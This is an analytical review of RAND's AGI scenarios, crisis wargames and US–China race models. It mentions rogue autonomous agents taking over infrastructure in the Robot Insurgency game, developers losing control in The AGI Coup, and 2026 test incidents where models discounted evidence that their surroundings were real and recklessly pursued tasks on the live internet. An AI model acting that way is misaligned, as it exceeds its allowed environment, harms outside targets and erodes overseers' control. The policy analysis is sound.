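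In "The Corked Bottle", an AI malfunction, perhaps one that damages critical infrastructure, frightens governments into a treaty that restricts AGI and opens data centers to international monitoring. The United States and China both sign and then cheat, but development still slows a great deal. Neither gains a clear advantage, and each watches the other for suspicious scientific or economic breakthroughs. This scenario requires the malfunction to happen early enough and AGI to remain too expensive for smaller groups to build.

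"Mushroom Cloud Computing" begins with a growing American lead. China, short of advanced chips, fears falling behind permanently and takes drastic action, perhaps threatening to seize Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips. Both countries could lose heavily if the conflict escalates. China's belief that AGI will be decisive could start a war even if it is false. RAND compares this to Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor under American economic pressure, but notes that China, unlike Japan in 1941, has nuclear weapons and deep ties to the world economy, which might restrain it.

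Pavel and colleagues don't rate the scenarios by whether the first mover keeps its lead, but their descriptions mostly give the answer.

| Scenario | Centralization | Outcome for the United States | Does the first mover keep its lead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Several developers | Gains, along with its allies | No single first mover; the allies' lead grows through adoption and chip limits |
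| Cold War 2 | Several developers, mainly two states | Loses its edge over China | No; the rival catches up |
| The Wild Frontier | Many developers | Loses power, as its rivals do | No; AGI spreads too easily |
| The Corked Bottle | A few states | No clear gain; lasting mistrust | No one openly reaches AGI |
| The New '90s | One country | Gains the most | Yes |
| Authoritarian Advantage | One country leads | Loses influence to China | China keeps a lead in using AGI; who built it first is unstated |
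| The AGI Coup | A few companies | Loses power, as all governments do | No; the developers lose control |
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | One country leads | Risks a major war | Unresolved; China acts to stop the lead from becoming permanent |

The New '90s is the only scenario in which a state clearly comes first and stays ahead. In scenarios where the coalition or China holds a lasting lead, the lead comes largely from adopting AGI faster, much as Horowitz's work on military technology would predict. According to the scenario report, it is unclear whether technical leadership brings a geopolitical advantage, since a country that follows quickly might get most of the benefit. A separate RAND report uses the concept of "decisive economic advantage" to examine when an early lead in AGI becomes lasting dominance. The eight scenarios leave that question open, so they don't depend on the strong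 form of the decisiveness assumption.

The eight scenarios can't support the main claim Pavel and colleagues draw from them, that centralization is a "crucial determinant" of who gains power. The report includes one scenario for every combination, so each of the four outcomes appears once with several developers and once with a single leader. A reader who knows only how centralized development is can't tell who benefits. That depends on other assumptions, such as whether AGI favors attackers or which political system copes better with it. Centralization may well matter as much as the interviewees thought, but the evidence for that is their opinion.

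The scenarios grouped under halted development also fit that category poorly. The report defines a halt as stopping AGI before it can occur, so that it "has no impact on geopolitics". Yet in The Corked Bottle both powers secretly continue development, and in Mushroom Cloud Computing the prospect of AGI may cause a war.

### Testing a policy against the set

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes a related RAND method, robust decision making, which runs computer models hundreds or thousands of times to test how a plan performs in many possible futures. The eight AGI scenarios are written sketches and don't allow testing on that scale, but a reader can still consider how a policy would perform in each one.

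The effect of export controls on chips differs across the scenarios. They help the United States in the coalition scenario and can help it in The New '90s. In Cold War 2, China develops AGI despite American efforts to deny it the resources, and in The Wild Frontier, other manufacturers quickly learn to make the chips. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, the controls are among the grievances that drive China toward war.

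The policy therefore rests on at least two vulnerable assumptions: that China can't get enough chips elsewhere, and that it will tolerate the shortage. A signpost for the first might be a Chinese factory that matches Taiwan's most advanced production, and a signpost for the second might be unusual military activity around Taiwan after a new round of controls. The United States could hedge by building more chip factories outside Taiwan, so that a blockade would do less damage.

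Pavel and colleagues say they used assumption-based planning to identify signposts, but their report doesn't list them, so an official can't easily tell which future is approaching. This is probably the report's most practical shortcoming, and RAND could fix it without predicting anything.

The authors recommend no specific policies for the individual scenarios, but they draw some broad lessons. They call investment in American leadership a "foundational strategy" because it helps in several of the good futures. But that investment also alarms China in Mushroom Cloud Computing, so it isn't a no-regret measure, one worth taking in every future. Work on making AGI safe and controllable comes closer, since it would help even in The Wild Frontier, though the most reckless developers there might ignore it.

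### Consequence over likelihood

Pavel and colleagues chose the futures that would matter most, which they call "perhaps unlikely". They argue that even a small chance of an enormous loss can justify preparing for it. They also quote the economist Thomas Schelling, who warned that planners tend to mistake the unfamiliar for the improbable and so never examine it. Dewar's book gives the example of a group of American officers who, in 1940, dismissed the suggestion that Japan might attack a naval base in Hawaii from the air.

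This is a sound reason to write strange scenarios, but, as with the five problems, preparing for one future can make another worse. Releasing AGI widely strengthens society against cyberattacks in the coalition scenario, but in The New '90s AGI favors attackers, and the danger of wide release leads Washington to take control. An official choosing between wide release and government control needs some idea of whether AGI is more likely to favor attackers or defenders.

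RAND's interviewers asked 26 experts which outcome they thought most likely and whether humanity was on a path to AGI. The report prints the questions but doesn't tally the answers. Twenty-six people chosen for their prominence in the field wouldn't make a reliable forecast, and they were discussing the earlier set of scenarios, but it would help to know whether they mostly agreed.

The authors' other basic choice was to assume that AGI is possible and will be transformative, so that they could explore what the transformation might look like. They argue that rapid progress, deep uncertainty and AGI's potential power make it urgent to prepare. To show that the subject deserves attention, they cite a survey in which AI researchers estimated a 50 percent chance that machines could do all human tasks by 2047. None of the scenarios has a date, and only The AGI Coup gives much attention to how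 fast progress might be.

Two of RAND's eight scenarios are meant to show governments stopping AGI, and in both the obstacle is a treaty or a conflict. None of the eight shows researchers trying to build AGI and failing, or succeeding but changing the balance of power only slightly. A set of scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) in Brussels does include futures in which AI progress levels off. Without such a case, officials can't use RAND's scenarios to judge what preparing for AGI would cost if it never came.

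Judging outcomes by national power also overlooks the possibility that the United States gains power while becoming less democratic. Several interviewees worried that AGI would concentrate power in a few governments or companies. The New '90s scenario gives one government control of the most advanced AGI and assumes that good policies prevent serious social disruption. If that government used AGI to entrench itself at home, the outcome would still count as a gain for the United States on the report's scale.

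## RAND's crisis games for senior officials

In each of RAND's "Day After AGI" games, a group of officials must advise the president about an AI crisis they don't yet understand. Each game covers a single moment on the way to a future like those in RAND's eight scenarios. By autumn 2025, RAND had run 52 games using nine crisis scenarios, according to Rich Girven on RAND's Substack. The total has since reached the hundreds.

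The format is much older than the interest in AGI. RAND first used "The Day After" exercises to study the spread of nuclear weapons and in 1995 adapted them to information warfare, which includes attacks on computer networks, according to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*. In the 1995 scenario, set around the year 2000, the United States and its allies fought Iran over a threat to Saudi Arabia. RAND ran the exercise six times in five months and revised it along the way. No such war broke out, but network attacks did become a serious problem for governments, so the practice may still have been worthwhile.

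### How a game runs

The games last two hours, and players don't have to prepare. In the usual version, the 10 to 16 players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that prepares advice for the president, and the facilitator chairs the meeting. Smith and colleagues asked players to represent the interests of their assigned posts without imitating anyone who had held them.

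In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on intelligence reports and public news about the crisis and answers their questions. The facilitator then leads a discussion of what the government should try to achieve, which of several courses of action it should take, and what could go wrong. In the second turn, the crisis worsens or changes direction, and the players advise the president again. At the end, the facilitator asks them to reconsider what they did in the first turn. Some groups also "backcast", or work backward from the crisis to find steps that could have prevented it.

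Notetakers record the discussion, and the RAND analysts who watched it sort the notes under three headings. Key issues are judgments that the players' advice depended on, such as who launched an attack. Capabilities are things the players wished the government had, such as a way to trace an AI agent to its owner. Playbooks are plans they wished had been written beforehand, such as one for disconnecting vulnerable infrastructure. The notes include needs that the discussion only implied as well as those players stated, so the results partly reflect the analysts' interpretation.

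RAND sets the games 12 to 18 months in the future. Players assume that, apart from the crisis itself, technology, politics and known security weaknesses are about the same as today. Smith and colleagues chose this short interval because AI is improving quickly and they wanted to explore what a near-term crisis could look like. The date is an assumption made for the games, and Girven describes their goal as preparedness rather than prediction.

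The crisis in Robot Insurgency, the scenario that Smith and colleagues describe, was even closer in time. RAND began running the game in spring 2025 and dated the invented attack to late 2025 or early 2026. No such attack happened in those months. That doesn't count against the game, but a player could easily have come away thinking that RAND expected a disaster within a year.

Assuming that the rest of the world stays the same also affects what players conclude. In Robot Insurgency, AI agents can take over factories, while their defenders have only today's tools. Companies able to build such agents would probably also have sold defensive versions, so the game may make the government look more helpless than it would be. The assumption seems reasonable for a crisis only a year away, because power grids and federal agencies change slowly, but it would be much harder to defend in a game set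 in 2035.

### Robot Insurgency

Smith and colleagues ran this scenario four times over two months, making small changes to sharpen the discussion. It begins with a cyberattack that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted systems across the United States, including self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the equipment that controls water and power. American intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world but can't tell who is responsible. The players have to decide whether to recommend military action against a suspected state and whether to shut down digital systems, which would also damage the economy.

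All four groups discussed who was behind the attack, because their advice depended on the answer. If China did it, players considered it an act of war. They wanted an assertive response that would also keep China from acting elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists did it, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI agent did it, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading.

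A government can't do all of this at once. Sending forces toward Taiwan would ruin any chance of getting Chinese engineers to help disconnect infected networks. If a rogue agent were responsible, it would keep spreading while the two countries prepared for a war over something neither had done. The opposite mistake could be just as bad. If China had launched the attack, American officials who shared details of their damaged networks would be helping it choose its next targets.

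Since players wanted China's help against both terrorists and a rogue agent, officials first need to know whether the Chinese government was behind the incident. That could be hard to establish even if investigators traced the agents to a Chinese company. The company might have released them on government orders, lost control of them during a test, or sold them to a criminal. Players therefore wanted a way to tell an accident from an intentional attack, as well as a way to identify an agent's origin or owner.

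RAND's designers withheld the attacker's identity in the first turn, so players naturally wanted to know it. Their preferred responses were incompatible, which is more informative. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, also ran cyber wargames. According to its report, republished by The Republic of Agora (2025), players responded more slowly and tentatively when they were less sure that a government was behind an attack. The problem therefore isn't unique to AI, and better attribution would be useful even if AGI never came.

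Uncertainty can also push officials to act quickly. RAND's players said that if they couldn't rule out further attacks, they would favor more aggressive responses and preventive steps, even disruptive ones. But officials also have reason to wait if they don't know who attacked. The CSIS report quotes a remark that describes this dilemma: "We need to stall for time, yet take forceful action."

One option is to take measures that make sense whoever is responsible. The players suggested strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that the attacker may have compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. They called these no-regret responses. The term fits stronger defenses and planning, but isolating a data center could cut off a hospital or a bank, and officials would regret that if the attacker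 had not compromised the center.

Every group wanted to shut down some of the machines under attack but doubted that the government could do it. Players didn't know which systems were most vulnerable or how to take them offline, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical infrastructure sectors. Private companies own most of the equipment, and many of the robots may come from foreign manufacturers. Some players proposed physical shutdown switches in the machines, since a compromised robot might ignore a command sent over a network. Two groups discussed the risks to security and civil rights. If the government could disable every connected car in an emergency, a hacker could exploit the same switch, or a government could use it to stop a protest.

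In the second turn, set a week later, players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

Every group now considered international cooperation vital, including with China, and wished the two governments had already set up a private channel for such an emergency. Every group also wanted to counterattack but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area and would also wreck the civilian equipment the government was trying to save.

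Players requested backup systems for finance, food and health care, and rules of engagement for an opponent that exists mainly in computer networks. Some wanted to better understand an AI agent's motives so that they could try to communicate with it. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised ordinary telecommunications, which would make it hard to coordinate anything. In two groups, players disagreed about what the public should do. Some favored a kind of civil defense in which people might destroy dangerous machines, while others thought vigilantes would smash equipment that the country needed to recover.

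Some players in each game argued that defending against AI attacks would require AI, and wanted a plan to keep developing it throughout the crisis. Continued development could conflict with the wish to isolate data centers, because developers need large ones to train and run their best models. The government would have to decide beforehand which centers to protect and keep running.

Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once rogue agents had spread this far, and concluded that the government had to prepare before a crisis. But RAND writes the second turn in advance, so a group that isolates the right data centers in the first turn still faces agents that have spread everywhere. The game can't test whether early action would have contained them. Players also get a confirmed culprit within a week, whereas a real National Security Council might wait months for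 a less certain intelligence judgment.

### Two Moonshots

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a scenario that RAND ran six times. Unlike Robot Insurgency, it centers on who reaches AGI first. In the first turn, US intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a program to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company announces that its system has crossed a performance threshold the company considers AGI, and asks the government for direct support.

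The players had to judge whether to believe either claim. China's timetable might be unrealistic, and a company that wants government support has a reason to say it has built AGI. Players therefore wanted the government to be able to assess both countries' advanced AI for itself. They also wanted officials and AI companies to agree on how to work together before the technology became more powerful.

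Participants debated what was slowing the AI companies down. Many recommended investing capital and relaxing energy regulations, and some identified private, sensitive or classified data that the government could let the companies use. All of these measures would speed up American development, but sharing classified data would also give foreign spies another reason to break into the companies.

Players disagreed most sharply about what it would mean for China to develop AGI first. According to Predd and colleagues, those who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage favored a more aggressive response. Players' views of that advantage also influenced how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI development but make relations with China less stable. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American development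 or hinder China's. Those who emphasized safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

This is roughly what we would expect if the decisiveness assumption drives policy. In a formal model, changing the value of coming first can make a careful state race, and a similar belief seems to have influenced real people, many of whom advise or have served in governments. But the players brought their beliefs to the game rather than having RAND assign them. Distrust of China may lead someone both to expect a lasting first-mover advantage and to favor aggressive measures, without the expectation causing the preference.

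RAND could easily test whether players' beliefs about the length of the first country's lead drive their choices. It could tell some groups that intelligence agencies expect the lead to last 20 years and others that they expect it to last six months, keeping everything else the same. If the groups that expected a long lead consistently chose more aggressive measures, the case that the belief drives the choice would be much stronger. No version of the game could show how long such a lead would actually last, which the players wanted the government to be able to assess quickly.

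Players' advice also depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. One official might take the company's announcement to mean that AI could now do the work of an unlimited number of very capable office workers, while another might think the system could start improving itself within weeks. They would recommend different things after hearing the same briefing, and might seem to disagree about China because they were using different definitions of AGI.

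Predd and colleagues write that the aggressive options would have required the government to bypass its normal procedures. Those procedures are slow partly because they give lawyers, budget officials and other departments a chance to object. A belief in a decisive advantage could therefore make officials more willing to take dangerous steps and lead them to exclude the people most likely to prevent those steps.

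The design probably encourages some of this urgency. Players are first told that a rival plans to have AGI in a year. They all play the American side, so Beijing's only responses to an aggressive move are those RAND wrote in advance. In CSIS's *Red Kraken* exercise on July 21, 2026, a bipartisan group from two House committees played Washington against a custom AI agent playing Beijing. CSIS trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. A model trained on past operations may not predict what Xi Jinping would do in a new kind of crisis, but an active opponent at least makes players deal with the consequences of their choices.

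### A pandemic, an economic crisis and a European version

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) summarizes ten games with 119 players, including senior officials, analysts and subject-matter experts. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus created with the help of AI, and it causes a pandemic. Several governments and other groups then race to get similar weapons.

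The players argued over whether AI strengthens existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally. They also debated whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people likely to misuse them, and how far restrictions would hold back science and business. They had to consider what would deter other states from acquiring such weapons, though deterrence would have done little to prevent the accident that started the crisis.

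The players gave the highest priority to better disease surveillance and early warning. This is one of the more convincing recommendations in the series because these systems would detect natural outbreaks as well as artificial ones, so the government could justify paying for them even if it thought AGI was decades away. According to a summary by ThinkTankWeekly, the players also doubted that anyone could contain advanced AI capabilities and preferred to build resilience, partly through more medical countermeasures. If they were right about containment, limits on AI models could allow more time for these preparations but couldn't replace them.

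RAND ran its largest published set of games, 26 on economic disruption, between April 2025 and May 2026 with people from government, business and civil society. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) combines the results of two scenarios, one about an economic crisis and one about business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could eliminate whole categories of jobs very quickly and overwhelm the programs that support people out of work. The report's main finding is that the disruption "could outpace every tool the government currently has to respond".

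The near-unanimity is weak evidence about the labor market because the scenarios begin with severe disruption, and players who accept that premise are likely to find existing programs inadequate. A two-hour emergency meeting is also better suited to a cyberattack than to unemployment, which usually builds over months as companies decide whom to replace. Congress and the states might have time to extend benefits in a slower crisis. The games do give labor departments a practical reason to study their claims systems, and they could work out how many new claims per week those systems can process before they fail.

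Girven said RAND planned to publish results from another scenario, Cyber Surprise. RAND Europe developed a European version of the games, also about cyberattacks, with the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and Mila (a research institute in Quebec). *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members whose government had funded a successful AI company. Criminals were using the company's fictional model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks.

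European players spent much of their time deciding whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and they had trouble acting against a company that their own government had supported. They had no independent way to evaluate the model, so they had to rely on the developer's assessment. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. Anyone could download and run it, so pressure on the first company no longer helped much.

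The FlowGPT scenario doesn't require AGI or a race between great powers. Yet the European officials wanted some of the same things as the American players, including technical experts who could judge a company's claims, a survey of vulnerable infrastructure, and plans written before the emergency. These needs are more credible because they don't seem to depend on one country's players or on a premise about superhuman AI.

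### Who played, and what the games can prove

Smith and colleagues first invited current and former officials whose offices dealt with AI policy, then people from national security agencies that AGI might affect. They also invited policymakers who had shown an interest in AI and people recommended by invitees or RAND's AI experts. This is a sensible way to find knowledgeable players, but officials who think AGI is a fantasy are less likely to be recommended or to give up two hours to play. The games therefore can't show what the national security community as a whole believes.

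Most of the players in Robot Insurgency were analysts, not senior officials. Of the 50 players listed, 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, and 17 were current or former government principals or staff. Eleven of those 17 played in the last game, which had no analysts. In the game before it, junior analysts filled nine of the 12 seats. Former deputy secretaries took part in the series, but a finding that "participants" wanted something may come mostly from researchers who study AI for a living.

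Officials in the last game, like the other groups, wanted to cooperate with China in the second turn and doubted that the government could shut down machines on a large scale, so these views did not come only from analysts. But the four runs were not independent tests, because all the groups heard nearly the same story and RAND wrote the courses of action that their imaginary staffs presented. If cooperation with China was on the list each time, its popularity is weaker evidence than if each group had thought of it unprompted.

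The games also record what players said they needed, which may differ from what would work. Players in Robot Insurgency didn't have to pay for anything, and Smith and colleagues listed seven capabilities and five playbooks. A real budget office would ask which to buy first. Giving players a fixed sum to divide among attribution, backup systems and secure communications would show much more about their priorities.

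As a useful next step, Smith and colleagues propose giving future players some of the capabilities that earlier ones requested and seeing whether they help. A group that could trace the attack within a day, for instance, might avoid a confrontation with China. But the facilitator would simply declare that the tracing had worked. Testing whether investigators can identify an AI agent's owner requires real investigators and software.

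The games seem most trustworthy in revealing what people don't know. When experienced officials can't name the systems they would disconnect or explain how to do it, that is direct evidence of a gap, and the realism of the attack matters little. RAND or Congress could ask the relevant departments for their shutdown plans. If adequate plans existed and the players hadn't heard of them, the remedy would be training rather than new equipment.

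### The invented crises and the events of 2026

In 2026, AI models did break into real outside systems, though on a far smaller scale than in Robot Insurgency. Anthropic, Meta and Google all confirmed that this had happened during tests of their models. Anthropic described four cases in a September 2026 assessment. In each, it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

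Unlike RAND's players, investigators in these cases could work from a developer's own records of its tests. Classifying what had happened was harder. Players had wanted to know whether an attack was accidental or intentional, but the events Anthropic described were not clearly either. People made the configuration error by accident, and nobody at the company had ordered an attack on a real target. Yet Anthropic judged the models' behavior misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. A government playbook would need a category for such cases, since a foreign victim might otherwise treat one as a deliberate American attack.

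Much of what the public knows about the incidents comes from the companies themselves, much as the European players depended on the developer's account of FlowGPT. This supports the American players' request for government experts who can examine a model quickly. However, the incidents do not support the second turn of Robot Insurgency, because no model went on to spread through the world's infrastructure beyond anyone's control.

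The other comparison is with Two Moonshots, in which a company with a powerful model asks the government for help. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department instead used export controls to force Anthropic to take its two most advanced models off the market, Lawfare reported that October. The models were withdrawn on June 12 and returned on July 1. Officials needed neither a new law nor a special playbook, so the government had more power over AI companies than one might guess from the players' worries.

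That power has limits that matter in RAND's scenarios. An order can stop an American company from selling access to a model that runs in its own data centers, but it can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, like the one in the second turn of the European game. It also wouldn't affect agents that had copied themselves to computers around the world.

The designers expect US policy on AGI to develop mostly through crises, and the June episode only partly fits that expectation. Using export controls against a single company looks a lot like making policy case by case, and the Lawfare article describes the result as a licensing system in practice. But an executive order the same month called for a voluntary framework to give the government early access to top models, which is an attempt to set rules in advance. Games that begin after a crisis has started therefore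 leave out part of how the United States is making its AI policy.

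## RAND's game-theory models of the US–China race

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at RAND in 1950. In it, police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both talk and end up worse off than if both had kept silent. In the RAND paper *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) asked whether the United States and China are in the same position. They concluded that the answer depends on whether the benefit of being first outweighs the danger of hurrying. In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) modeled a race in which the two countries can sabotage and attack each other, and found less room for cooperation.

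### Racing or holding back

In the basic model by Abraham and colleagues, each government chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate by taking resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one country then develops AGI and receives a payoff of A. The other receives B, the value of adopting a technology its rival invented. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of developing AGI. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance is x, between zero and one half.

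If either country accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents the added danger of losing control of AGI, of misuse, or of a conflict between great powers. Both governments know and agree on all these numbers.

In an example with invented numbers, coming first is worth 140 and coming second is worth 60. A country that holds back while its rival races has a 25 percent chance of coming first. A catastrophe would lower each country's payoff by 200, and racing adds a 5 percent chance of one, so c, the expected loss added by racing, is 10.

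Game theorists label the four possible payoffs with letters. If both countries hold back, each can expect R (reward), or 100, which is the average of 140 and 60. A country that races alone can expect T (temptation), or 110, which is 75 percent of 140 plus 25 percent of 60, minus 10. The country that holds back alone can expect S (the sucker's payoff), or 70. If both race, each can expect P (punishment), or 90. The table gives the American payoff first.

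| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 100, 100 | 70, 110 |
| **United States races** | 110, 70 | 90, 90 |

The United States does better by racing whether China holds back (T > R) or races (P > S). China reasons the same way, so both race and get 90 each when they could have had 100 each. Any payoffs in the order T > R > P > S produce this dilemma.

If both governments come to believe that racing adds a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, the expected loss rises to 30, so T, P and S each fall by 20. Holding back is now better against a rival that holds back, by 100 to 90, but racing is still better against a rival that races, by 70 to 50. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither country can do better by changing only its own choice. In one, both hold back and get 100 each. In the other, both race and get 70 each. Abraham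 and colleagues call this a coordination game. It is also known as a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together only if none of them leaves to chase a hare.

In general, a country that races against a restrained rival gains an extra (0.5 − x)(A − B), before subtracting the cost c. Abraham and colleagues show that the game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is larger than c and a coordination game if it is smaller. In the example, the gain is 20, so restraint becomes stable once the added chance of catastrophe passes 10 percent.

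But in this model, no amount of danger eliminates the equilibrium in which both race. A country whose rival is racing faces the danger anyway, so it may as well try to come first. If racing added a 60 percent chance of catastrophe, two racing countries would each have an expected payoff of −20, but a country that dropped out alone would have an expected payoff of −40. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the term "suicide region" for a similar situation, in which states race although they expect racing to harm them, because coming second would be worse. The paper is pessimistic about voluntary pauses because they leave the payoffs unchanged. That objection is strong in a prisoner's dilemma but weaker in a coordination game, where a pause can work without changing the payoffs if it convinces each side that the other will keep to it.

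### Where the decisiveness assumption enters

Suppose the danger stays at 15 percent but AGI is more decisive, so that coming first is worth 180 and coming second only 20. The average is still 100, so R and P don't change. T rises from 90 to 110, S falls from 50 to 30, and the prisoner's dilemma returns.

| Payoff (invented numbers) | 5% danger, first 140, second 60 | 15% danger, first 140, second 60 | 15% danger, first 180, second 20 |
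|---|---|---|---|
| T: race alone | 110 | 90 | 110 |
| R: both hold back | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| P: both race | 90 | 70 | 70 |
| S: hold back alone | 70 | 50 | 30 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Coordination game | Prisoner's dilemma |

Setting T and S therefore fixes the decisiveness assumption in advance. Readers can change those two numbers more easily than they can change the beliefs that players bring to a game such as Two Moonshots. However, because A is the total present value of developing and adopting AGI first, it can be the same for a huge lead that lasts a year and a modest one that lasts for decades.

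Abraham and colleagues describe their model as a "neutral, objective way" to discuss the race. The algebra is neutral in that it allows either game. Because they don't estimate A, B or c, they can't tell officials which game the United States and China are playing, yet their title names only one. RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a newsletter issue about the study, is worded more carefully, saying that a prisoner's dilemma "could" play out.

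Other modelers have reached opposite conclusions by choosing different payoffs. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a state's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. That formula has no term for catastrophe, so the risk of one gives neither state a reason to slow down. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because they think cooperation and deterrence would both reduce the risks. The higher value turns their matrix into a stag hunt. Their reasons may be good, but the matrix assumes them and so provides no evidence for them.

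The prize and the danger may also be connected, though Abraham and colleagues treat them as independent, a limitation they acknowledge. As with the crash national program, a more decisive AGI gives rivals more reason to attack, and *The Manhattan Trap* argues that racing for such an advantage also raises the risk of losing control. In the last column of the table, raising the danger from 15 to 25 percent would increase the cost to 50, more than the gain of 40 from racing, and make restraint stable again. Strongly believing that AGI would be decisive therefore doesn't necessarily create a prisoner's dilemma.

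### Many rounds and faster detection

Governments revise their plans as they learn, so Abraham and colleagues also built a version with many rounds. In each round, AGI doesn't arrive with probability p, and the countries collect interim returns from ordinary progress in AI. The game ends when AGI arrives.

If each country must stick to one strategy throughout, a long wait for AGI favors restraint only when restraint brings better interim returns than racing. The report gives no evidence that it does. A country that raced would presumably get better commercial and military AI along the way, in which case a longer wait makes racing more attractive.

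Countries that can react to each other have another way to sustain restraint. Under a strategy called grim trigger, both hold back until one cheats, and then both race for good. If the interim returns are the same whatever the countries do, then under RAND's formula a country benefits from cheating only if the gain from racing, multiplied by the chance that AGI arrives before the other side responds, is greater than the cost, c. In the first invented example, the gain is 20 and c is 10, so the threat deters cheating if that chance is below one half.

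Even in a prisoner's dilemma, both countries can show restraint if AGI is far enough away and each detects cheating quickly. The assumed timeline matters mainly relative to the speed of detection. If AGI might be six months away and inspectors need a year to notice a violation, the threat of retaliation does little to deter cheating.

The threat also works only if the countries are unsure when the game will end. If both knew which round was the last, each would race in it because no punishment could follow. Neither would then have a reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so both would race from the first.

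A less obvious simplification is that p doesn't depend on what the countries choose. In the model, racing affects who gets AGI but doesn't bring it sooner, so a mutual slowdown gains no time for safety research or for adapting to AGI. The model therefore leaves out one of the main reasons people propose slowing down. Abraham and colleagues suggest that later models could let p change as knowledge accumulates, or allow for AGI never arriving.

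### Other simplifications

The basic model assumes that one racing country creates as much danger as two. If one racer instead added a 15 percent chance of catastrophe and two added 30 percent, with the original prizes of 140 and 60, a country facing a racing rival would get 40 by racing and 50 by holding back. Holding back would then be the best choice whatever the rival did, so the equilibrium in which both race would disappear. Abraham and colleagues mention that this change would alter the game but don't work it out.

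*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows that the equilibrium depends on whose AI can cause a catastrophe. If only the winner's AI can, restraint is the sole equilibrium only when catastrophe is certain, but if the loser's AI can too, restraint can be the sole equilibrium across a range of high probabilities. The second assumption seems more realistic, since a laboratory a few months behind could still lose control of a dangerous system.

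Some researchers question whether racing adds danger overall. In RAND's 2025 volume on the AGI race, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could improve stability, because governments are likely to misjudge each other during the ambiguous period before AGI. In the same volume, Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, links racing to cutting corners. If both effects are real, c is the difference between them and might be smaller than people who worry only about safety assume.

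The model also leaves open whether it is better to come second. B could exceed A if copying AGI turned out to be much cheaper than inventing it. Both countries would then prefer to hold back, because a country that raced would be paying for research that mostly benefits the other side.

Both RAND models have two players, the United States and China. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide their companies' choices. The US government can restrain a company, as it did when it made Anthropic withdraw two AI models in June 2026, but holding every American laboratory to a baseline pace for years would be much harder. Each laboratory may fear that caution would only help a domestic rival.

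A third country could also undermine restraint. In the version with 15 percent danger and prizes of 140 and 60, mutual restraint is stable. But suppose that if both powers hold back, a third country has a 30 percent chance of getting AGI first and leaving each of them with 60, and that racing by either power would rule this out. The value of mutual restraint then drops from 100 to 88. Racing alone is still worth 90, so the prisoner's dilemma returns even though neither power distrusts the other more than before.

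### Root's games of sabotage

Root also starts with a one-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, but the alternative to cooperation is sabotage. Economic growth is highest if both countries cooperate, but sabotage is the dominant strategy (the best choice whatever the other side does), so they sabotage each other. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, a country can get ahead only by speeding up its own work, while in Root's model it can also slow its rival, for example by damaging a data center or corrupting the software used to train a model.

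Root then adds wonder weapons, repeated play and preemptive strikes, and finds that each strengthens the incentives to compete and makes the situation less stable. Wonder weapons raise T and lower S. The option of a preemptive strike gives both the leader and the country that is behind a reason to attack first.

The finding on repeated play is more surprising, because repetition can sustain cooperation in the model by Abraham and colleagues. The results probably differ because grim trigger works only if the victim of cheating can still retaliate. A country that expects a wonder weapon or a successful first strike to disable its rival has little reason to fear punishment in the next round.

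Michael Mazarr, also at RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that threats of sabotage aren't a credible deterrent, because intelligence about a rival's progress is unreliable and governments have no clear threshold for acting. This doesn't refute Root, since a government could quietly sabotage its rival without threatening to. But it suggests that a realistic payoff for sabotage should account for the risk of attacking too late, or of attacking a program that posed no threat.

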